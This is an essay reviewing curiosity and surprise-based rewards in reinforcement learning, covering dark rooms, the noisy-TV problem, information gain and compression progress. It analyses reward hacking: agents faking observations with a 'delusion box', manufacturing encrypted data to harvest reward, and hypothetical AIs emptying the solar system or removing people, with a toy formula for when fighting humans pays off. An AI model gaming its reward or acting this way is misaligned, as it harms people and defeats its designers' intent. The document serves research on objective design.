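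Small differences in the set-up matter too. In the Atari game Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the minimiser in this study scored zero. *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) found that a surprise minimiser did well, because avoiding surprise meant avoiding cars. The two studies used different learning algorithms, which may explain the different results. In the other Atari games tested in the 2021 paper, the minimiser hid from its enemies and scored poorly.

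### A dark room for language models

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, reports a similar collapse in language models. The models carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and earned 10 points for each completed task. At every step they also predicted what they would observe next, and received a small reward for improving on their previous prediction. This extra reward could total at most 0.1 points per episode. All eleven runs that kept the prediction reward on under the usual training settings failed. In ALFWorld, they ended with nearly perfect predictions and almost no completed tasks.

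A prediction bonus of 0.1 can strongly affect training despite a reward of 10 because of how the training method compares attempts. The model attempts the same task several times. The method divides the differences in score by their typical size within the group, then reinforces whatever scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails, the only differences left come from the prediction bonuses and small penalties for invalid actions, and the division magnifies them. For example, if four failed attempts earn bonuses of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, the division gives the same results as it would for bonuses a tenth as large. Wang tried bonuses of three sizes over a tenfold range, and all of them led to collapse. Removing only the division restored performance to the level of models trained without the bonus.

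The stated rewards made completing the task worth at least a hundred times as much as predicting perfectly. The dark room was therefore not the best-scoring behaviour, and the fault lay in the training. Giving prediction a small weight in a sensible objective doesn't guarantee that it will have little influence on the agent.

### Finding a quiet room and making one

Fickinger and colleagues tested a surprise minimiser in a set of rooms, some empty and some full of flashing lights. The minimiser stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face the wall. They define a dark room as any state whose observations have the lowest available entropy, so it needn't be dark. Facing a blank wall qualifies, as would watching the blank screen in the earlier example.

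They then removed this easy solution by having two programs take turns controlling the same agent. Explore scored points for leaving Control in surprising situations, and Control scored points for getting back to unsurprising ones. Control first learnt to walk to an empty room. Explore learnt to walk back to the flashing lights. Control then learnt to lock the door, which made it harder for Explore to get back in. The environment also had switches that turned the lights off, so an agent could remove the source of surprise altogether.

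An agent that finds a quiet room is useless but mostly harmless, because it leaves the rest of the world as it was. An agent that makes its surroundings quiet has to change them, and whether this is good depends on what was causing the surprise. The change is welcome if the agent clears Tetris rows or, in an illustration by Berseth and colleagues, builds a shelter against the weather, but less so if the surprises come from people's own movements. The minimiser that catches butterflies is more capable than the one that finds a quiet room, but it would also be more worrying in a town.

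### The emptied solar system

Scott Alexander's blog post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) gives an extreme example. Alexander imagines that Elon Musk's company xAI rewards an AI for acting curious. The AI might come to want as much knowledge as possible about every atom in the solar system, weighted by how interesting the knowledge is to humans. During training, it would uncover Mayan cities in Guatemala and send probes to the moons of Neptune. Once powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because it could be certain of knowing every fact about an empty one. In a milder version, an AI that is curious only about things that already exist bans people from having children, because children would complicate matters.

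Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Musk had suggested that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to know where humanity will go. Mowshowitz replies that the question is easiest to settle if humanity goes nowhere, assuming any mind's understanding will do. He adds that there are ways to make the universe more understandable, but "they're mostly not things you want".

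Whether emptying the solar system scores well depends on how the designer measures knowledge. Suppose there are 1,000 facts and the AI knows 900. If it destroys everything, there may be only one fact left, that nothing is there, and the AI knows it. The share of facts it knows rises from 90% to 100%, and the number it doesn't know falls from 100 to 0. But the number it does know falls from 900 to 1. An AI that maximises this last number would keep the solar system, at least until it thought of a replacement that contained more facts, such as a large amount of sand. Alexander's phrase "maximize your knowledge" could mean any of these three measures.

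The objective must also concern the world, not just the agent's own observations. An agent that only wants its cameras to show nothing surprising can cover the lenses, which takes far less effort than changing the world outside. It has a reason to interfere with that world only if someone might uncover the lenses.

Even then, the plan has to repay its cost, because taking a civilisation apart is full of surprises. Suppose that people cause the agent h bits of surprise a day, that getting rid of them would cost c bits in all, whether or not it works, and that the attempt succeeds with probability r. Over a horizon of T days, the attempt is worthwhile if

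r × h × T > c

If people cause the agent one bit of surprise a day, and fighting them would cause 10,000 bits with an even chance of success, T must be more than 20,000 days, or about 55 years. If the agent can first retreat to a bunker that blocks 99% of the disturbance, people cause it only 0.01 bits a day, and the required horizon grows to about 5,500 years. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the best choice depends on both the agent's power and its patience. A weak agent does best to hide, since it would probably lose a fight and find the fight very surprising. A stronger agent has a higher r and a lower c, so a shorter horizon is enough to make fighting worthwhile.

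Existing surprise minimisers are far below this threshold. The SMiRL programs played episodes of 500 steps, each starting with a blank model. They still learned to accept short-term surprise in order to reduce it in the long term. In the game HauntedHouse, the agent searched for doors, whose locations changed each time, because they led to a room its pursuers couldn't enter. Berseth and colleagues recommend research on minimising surprise without such episodes, which would lengthen the horizon.

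A designer could instead follow Friston and colleagues' reply by giving the agent expectations of a lively, inhabited Earth, so that an empty one would surprise it. There is some evidence that this works. When Berseth and colleagues filled the program's memory with a checkerboard pattern before a game of Tetris, it arranged the falling pieces into a checkerboard. But the designer would have to describe the desired world in advance, and the agent would have a reason to make people conform to that description. If it expected quiet streets at night, it could respond to a street festival by revising its expectations or by sending everyone home.

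## Maximising prediction error: the noisy-TV problem

An agent rewarded for prediction error has no reason to stay in a dark room, because the reward stops once it can predict the darkness. It gets more reward by going where its predictions are bad. Researchers often call this reward "curiosity", and it has helped programs explore mazes and play video games. But it also leads to the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent that finds a television showing static can keep getting reward for its bad predictions forever, without exploring anything else.

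### The case for curiosity

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that lead to reward. This works poorly when rewards are rare. Suppose a goal is 20 moves away, each step allows four possible moves, and only one sequence leads to the goal. A program moving at random will find it about once in a trillion attempts, and until then it has no reward to learn from.

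A reward for prediction error gives the program something to pursue in the meantime. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a maze of nine rooms, with the goal in the room furthest from the start. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it. Agents that were also rewarded for prediction error usually learnt to reach it every time.

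The same researchers trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. In three-quarters of the Atari games, the better version of their agent scored more points than random play, although it was never rewarded for points. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, each missing brick makes the pattern less familiar, so the agent kept hitting bricks. It also avoided losing, because a new game begins with the full wall, which it had seen many times. When curious agents controlled both sides of the tennis game Pong, neither gained anything by winning, and the rallies grew so long that they broke the software running the game.

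Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity suits games because designers build them to keep offering players something new. In some games, though, a curious agent did worse than random play.

### From raw error to learned features

Schmidhuber published an early version of the algorithm in 1991. It pairs the agent with a model θ, which learns to predict the results of the agent's actions. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, give its formula, and the whole procedure repeats five steps:

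1. The agent observes its situation s and takes an action a.
2. The model predicts the next situation, θ(s, a).
3. The agent observes the real next situation, s′, and receives a reward equal to the size of the error, ‖θ(s, a) − s′‖.
4. Training adjusts the model to make that error smaller next time.
5. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to earn more reward in future.

The fifth step sends the agent to find prediction errors, and the fourth step keeps removing them. The designer wants this because once a place becomes predictable, its reward disappears and the agent moves on.

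The procedure can work poorly when the situation is a camera image, because a model that predicts every pixel can make large errors about small, irrelevant details. Burda and colleagues found that pixel prediction worked badly in every environment where they compared methods. In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues instead had the model predict a short numerical summary of the image, called its features. The features come from a network that predicts which action the agent took between two successive images. This network needs only the parts of the image that the agent's actions affect, so it can ignore things like trees swaying in the background.

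The reward is then the squared distance between the predicted and actual features. If the model's predictions follow a normal distribution of fixed width, this is the same as rewarding surprise, up to a constant and a change of scale. Features from a network with random, untrained weights did nearly as well in the Atari games, beating random play in 70% of them.

### Errors that never shrink

Prediction error is a useful reward only as long as it comes from ignorance. Suppose the next value has a mean of μ and a variance of σ², and the model predicts m. The expected squared error is

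(m − μ)² + σ²

Learning reduces the first term to zero as m approaches μ, but not the second, which is the irreducible uncertainty.

If the agent's error in a room starts at 100 and halves with each visit, while its error at a television next to it is always 10, an agent that always chooses the larger error visits the room four times, earning 100, 50, 25 and 12.5. A fifth visit would earn only 6.25, so it switches to the television permanently. The stronger the noise, the less the agent learns before it gets stuck. It would visit the room seven times if the television's error were always 1, but only once if it were always 60.

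Burda and colleagues had seen no sign of the problem in their games, so to test for it they returned to the nine-room maze, added a TV, and gave the agent an extra action that switched the TV to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, both with features learnt by guessing actions and with random features. With long enough training, the agents still sometimes learnt to reach the goal consistently. They were rewarded for reaching the goal as well as for prediction error, so the experiment measured how badly noise distracts an agent from a task, not what an agent with no other reward would do.

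Two months later, the problem appeared in a game with no added television. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player crosses many dangerous rooms to find keys and treasure. To stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, they made the game sometimes repeat the previous action at random. An agent at the boundary between two rooms therefore couldn't predict whether its next step would take it across. The agent rewarded for prediction error ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Its average score was 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no curiosity reward. In another game, Venture, the same reward raised the average score from 0 to 1,712.

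Prediction error can persist even when nothing is random. The paper on Montezuma's Revenge lists four causes of error: too little training data, randomness in what the model has to predict, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and a training process that fails to find the best available predictions. Only the first is a good reason to explore. An encrypted film, for example, is determined by the original film and the key, but a small network without the key can predict it no better than static.

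### Ideal agents hooked on noise

Theorists have found the same failure in agents with unlimited computing power. Their starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which keeps a weighted mixture of hypotheses about its environment. If hypothesis ν has weight w(ν) and gives observation e the probability ν(e), the mixture gives e the probability

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e)

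In 2011, Laurent Orseau defined an agent that maximises its own surprise, with utility −log ξ(e). Here ξ(e) is a sum over the agent's hypotheses, in which each hypothesis ν contributes its weight multiplied by the probability ν(e). In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter label these two factors "uncertainty" and "noise". The weights represent what the agent doesn't know about its world, and the probabilities represent how random the world is under each hypothesis. Either factor can make ξ(e) small, and the utility doesn't distinguish between them because it depends only on the total.

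This does no harm in a deterministic world, where every hypothesis gives each observation a probability of 0 or 1. ξ(e) is then the combined weight of the hypotheses that predicted e. Observing e eliminates the others, as each new symbol did on the screen with the unknown pattern, so the agent learns whenever it is surprised.

The agent's total surprise is also limited in a deterministic environment. If the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the limit is 10 bits, because each bit of surprise halves the total weight of the surviving hypotheses, which always include the true one. Once one place can no longer surprise the agent, it has to look elsewhere. Orseau proved that in deterministic environments such an agent eventually does as well as possible by its own utility. But in a random environment, a single source of noise can surprise the agent indefinitely.

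*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis at the Australian National University, shows this in a gridworld, a small maze of square tiles. In its "Hooked on Noise" demonstration, a tile next to the starting position produces random observations from a large set. The surprise-seeking agent stays with it and stops exploring, as does a similar agent with the utility −ξ(e). An agent that values changes in its beliefs ignores the noise and explores normally.

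A hypothetical example shows why the noisy tile attracts the agent. Suppose the tile displays one of 256 symbols at random at each step, so each symbol carries 8 bits of surprise. On an ordinary tile, the agent senses only whether there is a wall on each of the four sides, which carries at most 4 bits on average. Even if all 100 tiles of a ten-by-ten grid carried that much, exploring them would yield only 400 bits, which the noisy tile supplies in 50 steps.

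Another experiment in the thesis used a maze with a dispenser that gave a reward three times in four, and no tile designed as a trap. The agents knew everything about the maze except where the dispenser was. Once the surprise-seekers found it, its rewards were the only thing they still couldn't predict, so they stayed there. They explored about 66% of the maze on average, while the agent that values changes in belief explored 77%, partly because it wandered at random once it had nothing left to learn.

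Staying on the dispenser is also the best way to collect rewards. Both surprise-seekers collected more than an agent designed to maximise reward, a result for which Aslanides had no good explanation. But the surprise-seekers stayed because the rewards were irregular. A reward with a probability of 3/4 carries about 0.81 bits of surprise per step. A dispenser that gave a reward every time would have yielded more reward, but no surprise once the agents had learnt where it was. A designer who looked only at the rewards collected could therefore mistake surprise for an excellent objective.

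### Four partial repairs

Features learned by training a network to guess the agent's actions can filter out noise that the agent can't influence, but they don't help much if the agent can change the TV's channel, as it could in Burda and colleagues' experiment. A changed picture is then a good clue to which action the agent took, so training encourages the network to keep that information. The features can also leave out important things that the agent can't immediately affect.

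Random network distillation, the method in the paper on Montezuma's Revenge, changes what the model predicts. A network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The numbers are arbitrary, but the same observation always produces the same ones, so the correct prediction doesn't depend on chance. The error is high for unfamiliar observations and falls as the second network trains on similar ones. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that received this error as a reward averaged 8,152 points, above the human average of 4,753.

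A powerful enough learner might copy the fixed random network exactly, which would remove the reward everywhere, including in places the agent had never seen, but Burda and colleagues found that ordinary training didn't generalise that well in a test with handwritten digits. Static is a more practical problem. The fixed network always produces the same output for the same picture, but static hardly ever repeats a picture, so the error can stay high.

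Agents trained with this method also developed an odd behaviour that its inventors call "dancing with skulls". Once an agent had collected all the points it knew how to get reliably, it would jump back and forth over a moving skull or slip in between laser gates. The inventors suggest that the agent keeps getting rewarded for these moments because they are hard to reach and so remain rare in its experience. In a game, the agent loses a life at most, but a robot with the same reward might seek out dangerous situations because it had rarely survived them.

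A simpler repair is to base the reward on visit counts instead of prediction error. For example, the agent might receive 1/√n for its nth visit to a place, so the hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first. Noise can't keep this reward high if the agent can recognise places. But nearly every camera image is new, so researchers have to estimate how similar each one is to earlier images, and static may again look new every time. Visit counts also treat all places alike, whether or not there is anything to learn in them.

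The fourth repair trains several models and rewards the agent where their predictions disagree. Suppose each model is trained on its own 100 tosses of a fair coin, recorded as 0 or 1, and predicts the average of those tosses. The squared error for the next toss stays at about 0.25, but the variance between the models' predictions is about 0.0025 and falls further with more tosses, so the agent's reward for watching the coin shrinks. The main disadvantage is that training several models takes more computation. Their predictions may also take a long time to converge on complicated noise.

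### Tests with deliberate noise

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, give the problem a formal definition. They write the next observation as

o′ = g(s′, a) + ε

where g(s′, a) is the part fixed by the new state of the world and the agent's action, and ε is noise that has nothing to do with how the world works. As ε grows, it accounts for more and more of any reward based on novelty or prediction error. The noise may be present already, like a television that is always on, or it may start when the agent presses a button.

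Learning Progress Monitoring rewards an agent for improvement in its model's predictions. A second network estimates how large the model's prediction error would have been before its latest update, and the reward is that estimate minus the current error. Pure noise should earn no reward on average, because the update doesn't help the model predict it.

In a simple test with images of handwritten digits, a 0 was always followed by the same 0, and a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The new method's reward fell to zero for both after about 150 training steps. A second method, which estimates the noise and subtracts it from the error, took about 400 steps. Until then, it gave a higher reward for the random case, which would have drawn an agent towards it. A third method, which rewards observations for being unlike remembered ones, gave a higher reward for the random digits throughout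 the test.

Another test used MountainCar, in which a car has to build momentum to climb a hill. Hou and colleagues divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many each agent reached. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced the agent's observations with random numbers.

| Basis of the reward | Regions reached without noise | Regions reached with noise |
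|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance from remembered states | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Distance between successive states | 89.2% | 32.5% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error in learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learned features did almost as well as the best method when there was no noise and worst when the agent could produce it, as one would expect if they keep whatever the agent's actions affect. Hou and colleagues describe their method as consistently superior with and without noise, but four other methods reached more of the space in the noiseless version. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is also doubtful, because each figure is an average of only five runs and the new method's standard deviation was 14.6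 percentage points, more than twice the lead.

The evidence from a three-dimensional maze is stronger. Learning Progress Monitoring visited more of the maze's 2,176 states than any other method, both when one wall displayed static and when standing idle made a random photograph appear. Without noise, the method based on distance from remembered states was narrowly ahead. In the game Space Invaders, the method that scored highest without noise scored zero when idling produced random photographs, while Learning Progress Monitoring lost only 3.9% of its score. An agent's performance without noise is therefore a poor guide to its performance with noise.

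### Worse than wandering at random

Bhaskara and Wang's comparison is useful because it includes an agent with no curiosity. Their world is a grid of 900 cells, each showing a picture of 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, each cell's picture never changes. In the noisy right half, a cell shows a new random picture at every visit. Each agent starts at the border, just inside the noisy half, and a model learns to predict the picture from the agent's position. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured the model's average error on the left half, where perfect prediction is possible. A model that predicted one half for every pixel would have an error of about 7.07.

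| Basis of exploration | Final error | Share of last 5,000 steps in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Random network distillation, given the picture | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| Reduction in error after one update | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| Random movement | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Random network distillation, given the position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
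| Curiosity-Critic, told the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |

Four kinds of curiosity did worse than moving at random. The agent rewarded for prediction error spent almost all its time with the noise, and its final model was no better than one that had learnt nothing. The designer's choice of input mattered more here than the choice of method. Random network distillation failed when given the pictures but did slightly better than random movement when given only the position, which made it act like an approximate count of visits.

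The Curiosity-Critic in the table is Bhaskara and Wang's own method. It trains a second network to estimate how much error will remain at each place after learning, and rewards only error above that estimate. The second network's estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the true noise level after 400 steps, long before the model had learnt the pictures, because learning that a cell is unpredictable is easier than learning what a predictable cell shows.

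Bhaskara and Wang point out that this grid unusually favours random movement. It has no walls, and the learnable half begins next to the starting cell, so an agent moving at random soon reaches it. Random movement would do much worse in a maze with a long route to the learnable part. The results show that curiosity can be worse than no curiosity, but not how often that happens.

The poor result for visit counts is also hard to interpret. Bhaskara and Wang attribute it to time wasted on noisy cells, but the visit-count agent spent more of its late training in the learnable half than the random agent did and still had more than twice the error. A simpler version of the Curiosity-Critic, which used a table instead of a second network, spent only 32% of its late steps in that half and finished with an error of 1.91. The order of the visits may matter as well as their number, because the model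 trained on each picture only once, as it arrived, and could have forgotten earlier ones.

The experiment also measures success narrowly. The pictures in the learnable half are all shifted copies of one random pattern, so the agent whose model best memorises those meaningless pixels wins. The winning agent's reward distinguishes what a model can learn from what it can't, but a fixed table of random digits would also count as learnable.

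## Rewarding learning: information gain and compression progress

An agent can learn nothing from static, so it has no reason to watch static if it is rewarded only for learning. Learning Progress Monitoring and the Curiosity-Critic approximate such a reward with neural networks. Theorists have also defined this reward exactly, either as information gain or as compression progress.

### The knowledge-seeking agent

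The surprise-seeking agent that noise could trap comes from Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), which proposed it as a way to explore a world without a teacher or outside rewards. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, defined a successor that values changes in its own beliefs. It has a credence w in each of its hypotheses about the environment, and its utility for an observation e is

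u(e) = Ent(w) − Ent(w | e)

Ent is the entropy of the agent's credences, so the agent is rewarded for becoming more certain about which hypothesis is true. On the screen with the unknown pattern, it would receive 1 bit of reward for each of the first eight symbols.

For a single observation, this utility can differ from the Kullback–Leibler measure of information gain. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that a well is clean, and a test lowers its confidence to 50%. The Kullback–Leibler gain is 0.74 bits, but the entropy of the agent's beliefs has risen from 0.47 bits to 1, so its utility is −0.53. The agent still doesn't avoid tests that could make it less certain, because before the test the two measures have the same expected value, which is never negative.

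Aslanides derives a formula for that expected value:

expected gain = Σ w(ν) D[ν ‖ ξ]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of a hypothesis ν and the agent's overall prediction ξ, which is the weighted average of all its hypotheses' predictions. If every hypothesis gives each symbol on a noisy tile a probability of 1/256, then so does the average, and every divergence is 0. The agent gains information only where its hypotheses disagree. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that when there is no randomness, the goal of gaining information is the same as the surprise-seeker's goal.

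Orseau and colleagues show that their agent doesn't treat noise as information, even when its hypotheses include every random environment a computer could simulate. They also show that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. An agent that maximises reward may never learn this much, because it can stop exploring once it judges its current behaviour good enough.

The knowledge-seeking agent also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, since a trapped agent can learn nothing more. But this protection may not last in a small world. Suppose a lever has an even chance of sealing the agent in an empty room forever. Pulling it would reveal whether it does, which is worth 1 bit, and the rest of the building holds 100 bits. Pulling the lever first yields 51 bits on average, while exploring the building first and then pulling it yields 101. A patient agent therefore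 learns everything else first and then pulls the lever.

### Faked observations

An agent that can tamper with its own sensors might try to score well without learning. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box", which uses a program the agent chooses to alter its observations before they reach it. An agent that maximises reward uses the box to show itself the highest reward forever. If the maximum is 1 and the agent expects an average of 0.5 without the box, it will do this once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, if not sooner. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations fakes the observations that meet the goal. An agent that scores by predicting correctly has the box output something predictable, so its observations become as easy to predict as those in a dark room.

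The knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box because it knows the program it put in, so the output can't rule out any hypothesis about the world outside. Ring and Orseau argue this informally rather than proving it, and their argument concerns the early version of the agent in a world without randomness. The argument is still a strong point in favour of rewarding knowledge, because the other three agents all use the box to cheat.

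The argument assumes that the agent can work out what any program will output. A real agent can write a short program without knowing what the program will print after a billion steps, so its own computations can still surprise it. A designer who measures learning by what a limited agent manages to work out will therefore reward the agent for these computations.

### Recording the static

A printed table of random digits, unlike live static, holds lasting information because the agent can read it again. Once the agent has seen that page 40 begins with a 7, it can predict what it will find there tomorrow.

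A video recorder turns static into such a table. After watching an hour of recorded static, the agent can predict the whole recording. Even live static becomes worth watching while the recorder is running, since it reveals what will be on the recording. A one-terabyte disk holds 8 trillion bits, and the agent can wipe it and record more static.

Whether the agent is rewarded for this depends on how the designer wrote its hypotheses. The agent could have a single hypothesis, that the table's digits are random but stay the same once printed, or a separate hypothesis for each possible table, all equally likely. Both versions predict each digit with probability 1/10 at the first reading and with certainty at the second. With the single hypothesis, reading a million digits does not change the agent's credence in any hypothesis, so it earns nothing. With the separate hypotheses, it earns 3.3 million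 bits. An agent that divides its credence equally between the two versions earns half of that.

A designer could try giving the agent only hypotheses about general laws and treating everything else as chance. The agent would then ignore the table, but it would also get no credit for discovering where a river runs or how many moons a planet has. In Aslanides's maze, finding the dispenser counted as learning only because the agent had a separate hypothesis for each possible location. The formula for information gain doesn't determine which facts should have their own hypotheses.

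### When there is nothing left to learn

With a fixed, finite list of hypotheses, the agent's lifetime utility equals the entropy of its initial beliefs minus the entropy of its final ones. An agent that starts with 256 equally likely hypotheses can therefore get at most 8 bits of utility, however long it lives.

Aslanides says that the agent won't be satisfied until it is certain of the true hypothesis, but that it usually can't become certain. For example, no observation made today can refute the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. An agent that gives this hypothesis any weight has a reason to keep an emerald until Wednesday to check its colour. It can form similar hypotheses about every later date, though it will presumably give them very little credence.

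If the agent does become certain, every action has an expected utility of zero, so its next action depends on how the program breaks ties. Aslanides lets it choose at random, while Ring and Orseau use a fixed order. Neither method gives it a reason to preserve what it has studied. Once it had finished studying a forest, it would be indifferent between leaving the forest alone and burning it down, whereas a scientist would usually still want the forest to exist.

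### Compression progress

Schmidhuber's compression progress, the number of bits saved by a shorter description of old data, also has an exact formula. Let h be the agent's whole history of observations and actions, and let C(p, h) be the cost in bits of describing that history with a compression program p. When the agent replaces its old program with a better one, it receives

reward = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

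Schmidhuber's standard example is Newton's law of gravity, a short piece of code that greatly compresses records of falling apples and other objects. Einstein's general relativity allowed further compression by explaining small deviations from Newton's predictions.

Unlike information gain, compression progress doesn't require a new observation. An agent can get a reward for noticing a pattern in data it already has. For example, a simple statistical learner can't predict the digits of π better than by guessing, so it needs 3.3 million bits to encode a million of them. A short program can calculate them all, and an agent that discovers such a program saves nearly all of those bits.

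Compression progress also handles the table of random digits better. Each digit takes 3.3 bits to encode when the agent first reads it, and no later insight will shorten that encoding, so one reading earns no reward. Reading the table again adds a second copy to the history, but a compressor that can already detect repetitions makes no progress on that either. A neural network that has to memorise the table gradually could still earn reward for doing so.

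### The box that reveals its key

Schmidhuber presented the idea at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, and The New Atlantis (2009) covered the talk live. He said music offers discoveries because a listener can learn to compress it. Art also involves compression, and he mentioned an artist who could draw President Obama's face in five lines.

By Eliezer Yudkowsky's account, Schmidhuber proposed compression gain as the best utility function for an AI, since it would lead the AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that the AI could score much higher by building a device that encrypts a very regular stream of 1s and 0s with a secret key, then later reveals the key. The stream would look random until the AI received the key, when the AI could compress it all to something like "all 1s". The AI would get an enormous reward, although it had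 learnt nothing about the world except the key.

As long as the agent can store data exactly as they arrive, it can't save more bits in total than it receives. Ordinary experience falls well short of this limit, because the agent can predict much of it on arrival and some of the rest is noise that will never compress. Encrypted data whose key arrives later come very close to the limit. If a 256-bit key decrypts a billion bits, the agent eventually saves all but a few hundred or thousand of them. Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain could store a lifetime of about 3 billion seconds at 100,000 bits per second. An agent with the same capacity could fill its life with 300,000 such boxes, opening one every three hours or so.

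### What running time costs

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) works through Steve Rayhawk's version of the objection, which uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a long string that looks random. A seed of n bits produces a string of 2ⁿ bits, so a 30-bit seed gives about a billion. An agent that can't find the seed has to store the whole string. Once it has the seed, it can store that and a copy of the generator instead, and it can make the reduction in storage as large as it likes by increasing n.

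The saving disappears if descriptions are measured only by length, ignoring running time. The agent can then store roughly the first n bits of the string and a program that tries seeds until one produces those bits. This description is about as short as the seed itself, so learning the seed saves nothing.

Schmidhuber also considers a cost that includes running time:

cost = length of the program + log₂(running time)

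Under this rule, halving the running time is worth as much as saving one bit. Trying all the seeds takes about n × 2ⁿ steps, while printing the string from a known seed takes about 2ⁿ. Looks concludes that learning the seed saves only about log₂ n bits, or about 5 bits for a 30-bit seed.

A weakness in Rayhawk's version is that searching for a 30-bit seed takes only about 30 times as many steps as writing out the string, so an agent that can store the string can probably find the seed without help. A longer seed fixes this. Suppose a 256-bit seed produces the same billion bits. The search program's total still looks small on paper, at about 520 bits (256 for its length plus 264 for the logarithm of its running time). With the seed, the total is about 286, so learning the seed seems to save only 234 bits.

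But the search would take more than 10⁷⁷ steps, so no physical agent could run it. Schmidhuber's agent has to run its old compressor on the history to measure its progress, so it can't use a program it can't run. The compressor it can run stores the billion bits, and learning the seed then saves nearly all of them. As Looks points out, Schmidhuber intended the principle for this kind of limited agent.

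A theorem in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) quantifies the agent's difficulty. Suppose a secure pseudorandom generator produces a string of N bits, and let ε be the largest advantage that any efficient (polynomial-time) test has in telling such strings from truly random ones. Any efficient model then needs at least N − 2 − Nε bits on average to describe the string. If N is a billion and ε is one in a trillion, the model can save at most about 2 bits on average.

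Information gain and compression progress therefore have different optima. The table compares the two measures for a million digits from each of four sources. The ideal learner has unlimited computing time, knows how each source works, and has a separate hypothesis for every possible table and seed. The limited agent reads each source once and eventually finds or receives whatever would help it compress the digits.

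| Source | Information gain of an ideal learner | Bits saved by a limited agent |
|---|---|---|
| Live noise | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed random table | 3.3 million | 0 |
| Digits of π | 0 | Nearly 3.3 million |
| Generator with a hidden 256-bit seed | 256 | Nearly 3.3 million |

The ideal learner gets the most reward from the random table and gains nothing from encryption. The limited agent ignores the table but gets as much reward from the generator as from π. It could eventually run out of undiscovered mathematical constants with short programs, but it can always ask for another seed for the generator.

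### Making a mess and clearing it up

The box works because Schmidhuber's reward formula compares the old and new compressors on the same history. A billion random-looking bits make that history much longer, but the agent loses no reward when they arrive because both compressors have to describe them. It can therefore add such bits without penalty and then earn reward for learning to compress them.

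A designer could close this loophole by penalising the agent for every bit that new data add to its compressed history. Over a lifetime, the penalties and rewards would then add up to minus the length of the final compressed history. The box would yield no reward, but the agent would do best by receiving only data that compress to almost nothing, which would put it back in the dark room. The designer faces the same choice with an agent that fills tapes with static. Penalising the agent for the uncertainty it creates gives it a reason to prevent anything unpredictable from happening, but without that penalty it can go on filling tapes.

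Another option is to reward an agent for the structure it finds instead of the bits it saves. "Epiplexity" is roughly the length of the best model that an observer with limited computing time can use, excluding the remaining noise. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* shows that the output of a pseudorandom generator has little epiplexity, because no efficient model does much better than guessing. With the seed, the best model is still only a short program, so an agent rewarded for added structure would earn a reward for little more than the seed. But a different box could generate a long, arbitrary grammar and print sentences that follow it. The agent would find plenty of structure, and once it had learnt the grammar, the box could generate another.

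### Weighting the data

Looks suggests giving the agent prior weights for different kinds of data. The agent would get no reward for compressing the generator's output, but some reward for compressing knowledge from books or images of human faces. Looks calls this less elegant than the original principle but perhaps more practical, and thinks human curiosity works similarly, since people care about faces and relationships before they find any patterns in them.

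Weights of this kind would stop Rayhawk's agent, but Yudkowsky's box would still work with a small change, which is to put a portrait in it. The encrypted file looks like noise until the box reveals the key and the agent can decrypt it into an image of a face, which has a high weight. If the agent already has the portrait, it can now describe the file as "the same picture, encrypted with this key" and save almost the file's entire length. It can then repeat the process with the same portrait and a new key.

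If the designer gave no weight to data that look random on arrival, the agent would earn nothing for deciphering a real coded letter. Excluding only data that the agent scrambled itself seems better, but it would require tracking where all the data came from, including data from other machines that the agent had set up. It would also be hard to distinguish the box from an experiment, since a physicist who builds a particle collider also produces puzzling data on purpose.

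I think weighting is still an improvement. An agent that collects portraits is closer to what people wanted than one that collects seeds, and a designer can keep correcting the weights as the agent finds new ways to exploit them. But these corrections rely on the designer already knowing which data are worth understanding, and compression progress was supposed to be a way to identify those data.

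### Predicting future progress

A practical drawback of all these rewards is that an agent finds out how much it can learn from something only after making the effort to learn it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define interestingness as expected future compression progress and ask whether past progress helps to predict it.

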